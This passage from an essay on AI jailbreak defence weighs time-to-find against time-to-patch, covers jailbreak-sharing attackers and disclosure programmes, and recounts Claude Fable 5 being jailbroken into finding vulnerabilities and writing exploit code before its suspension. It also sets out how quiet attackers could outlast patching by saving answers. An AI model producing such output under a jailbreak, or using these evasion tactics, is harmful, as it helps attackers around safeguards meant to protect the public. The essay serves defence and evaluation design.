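Patching twice as fast helps a developer as much as making jailbreaks take twice as long to find, because only the ratio of the two times matters. This calculation overstates the defence in one respect, because an attacker can look for the next jailbreak while the current one still works. If searching takes less time than patching, such an attacker almost always has a working jailbreak.

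Attackers who share jailbreaks find a working one sooner. If 100 people would each need 100 days on average to find a jailbreak, and their break rates are constant, the group will find one about once a day. With daily patches, each member would then have a working jailbreak about half the time, compared with 1% for someone working alone. But a jailbreak that 100 people know is easier for the developer to discover.

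Developers seldom publish both dates needed to calculate time-to-patch. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI reported in ChatGPT agent within one business day, but these included conventional security vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) notes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Its account of one jailbreak also shows how hard the timing is to interpret.

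Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found a technique that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

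The model returned nineteen days after its suspension, but this isn't a clean measure of time-to-patch because Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready, and the period includes its review of the evidence with the government. Public users could exploit the bypass for at most about three days, because nobody had access after the suspension. Anthropic restricted access, the extreme response that Clymer and colleagues describe, although the export controls left it little choice. The case also began with a researchers' report, so it doesn't show how quickly a developer would notice a jailbreak that attackers were sharing.

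The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and Anthropic doesn't give a rate for variants. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Peng and colleagues largely avoided this in their experiment by adjusting the classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate the same, but a company with an urgent problem may accept more false alarms.

According to Anthropic, the bypass was minor, since several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, but it had a good reason to ask for an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. It proposed rating them by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how much human effort they take to use and how easily other people can obtain them. The last two roughly measure the effort of copying a jailbreak,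 which reports of red-teaming hours usually leave out.

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These commitments would shorten the time before work on a patch starts, but they don't set a deadline for finishing it.

Attackers can be much faster than that. According to CNAS (2026), a US think tank, Anthropic reported in its Fable 5 model card that AISI took hours to develop a jailbreak for single-turn conversations and days to extend it to longer agentic tasks. AISI's testers are far more skilled than most attackers, and Anthropic said after the suspension that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work. But if a skilled team needs days to find a jailbreak and a patch takes weeks, the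 top right of the table describes that team better than the bottom left.

### Encouraging people to report

A developer can't patch a jailbreak it doesn't know about, so time-to-patch depends partly on whether people report what they find. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* how developers could adapt methods from conventional software security. They thought that inviting outsiders to report jailbreaks could help keep AI safeguards effective after launch.

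Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* discusses two kinds of scheme, Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. The advice draws partly on AISI's experience as a judge in Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports a warning that sorting and managing the reports from a disclosure programme could take considerable resources. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, none of the 113 reports turned out to be a universal jailbreak, so most of the checking in an open programme may go into partial or useless attacks. Developers also need good security practices before starting one, because they might otherwise mishandle reports. The two bodies added that running a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

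They recommended that developers clearly define a programme's scope, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier. A developer that also recorded when each report arrived and when the fix took effect could publish its typical time-to-patch without revealing any jailbreak.

Some of the questions they left open affect what such a figure would mean, including how companies should cooperate on attacks that transfer between models. If a researcher reports a jailbreak to one company, that company may patch it in a day while the attack still works elsewhere for months. A non-disclosure agreement could make this worse by stopping the researcher from warning the other companies. They also asked how public these programmes should be and what rewards participants would need.

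### Attackers who stay quiet

Reporting schemes work best when the people who find jailbreaks want to share them. An attacker with a harmful purpose has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret, so a defence that relies on patches may never respond to it.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer learns of jailbreaks from its output classifiers, from the internet and from people it pays. It would miss a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers and that its finder never posts or sells. Peng and colleagues similarly assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if not in time to stop the answer.

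Evaluations that count patching can overestimate the effort a quiet attacker would need. Red-teamers submit their answers for grading, so the developer could learn of every successful jailbreak and patch it, including those its monitoring would have missed in normal use. To avoid this, the developer could patch only the jailbreaks that its ordinary monitoring detected or that someone made public.

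Patching also does little against an attacker who needs only a few answers. If the defender patches each jailbreak after three answers, an attacker who needs 60 has to find 20 jailbreaks, but one who needs three has to find only one, the same as without patching. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause substantial harm, and Clymer and colleagues leave open the problem of threats that develop too quickly for a response.

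The three-answer rule also depends on how attackers use the answers. A novice with a universal jailbreak could ask 60 questions on the first day, save the answers and work through them over the next two months. The daily patch would come too late to matter. Saving answers wouldn't help with questions that arise only when something goes wrong, and novices probably have many of those. But if a novice could usefully save even 30 answers, a test that patched after every three would overstate the protection.

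There are good replies to the objection. Peng and colleagues suggest that people may jailbreak a model for mildly harmful purposes before anyone uses the method for dangerous ones, giving the developer time to respond. The enthusiasts Inie and colleagues interviewed had little reason to hide their jailbreaks, and many working ones may therefore become public fairly soon. A harmful project that takes months also gives the developer more chances to notice the jailbreak or the repeated suspicious requests.

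None of these helps against someone who finds a new jailbreak alone, gets a few answers and stops. The difficulty of finding the jailbreak protects the public from that person, and a frozen test with isolated attackers is designed to measure that difficulty. A test that includes sharing and patching is more realistic for attackers who copy jailbreaks from others and need weeks of answers. A developer that worries about both kinds of attacker needs both tests, and an average of the results would not describe either kind.
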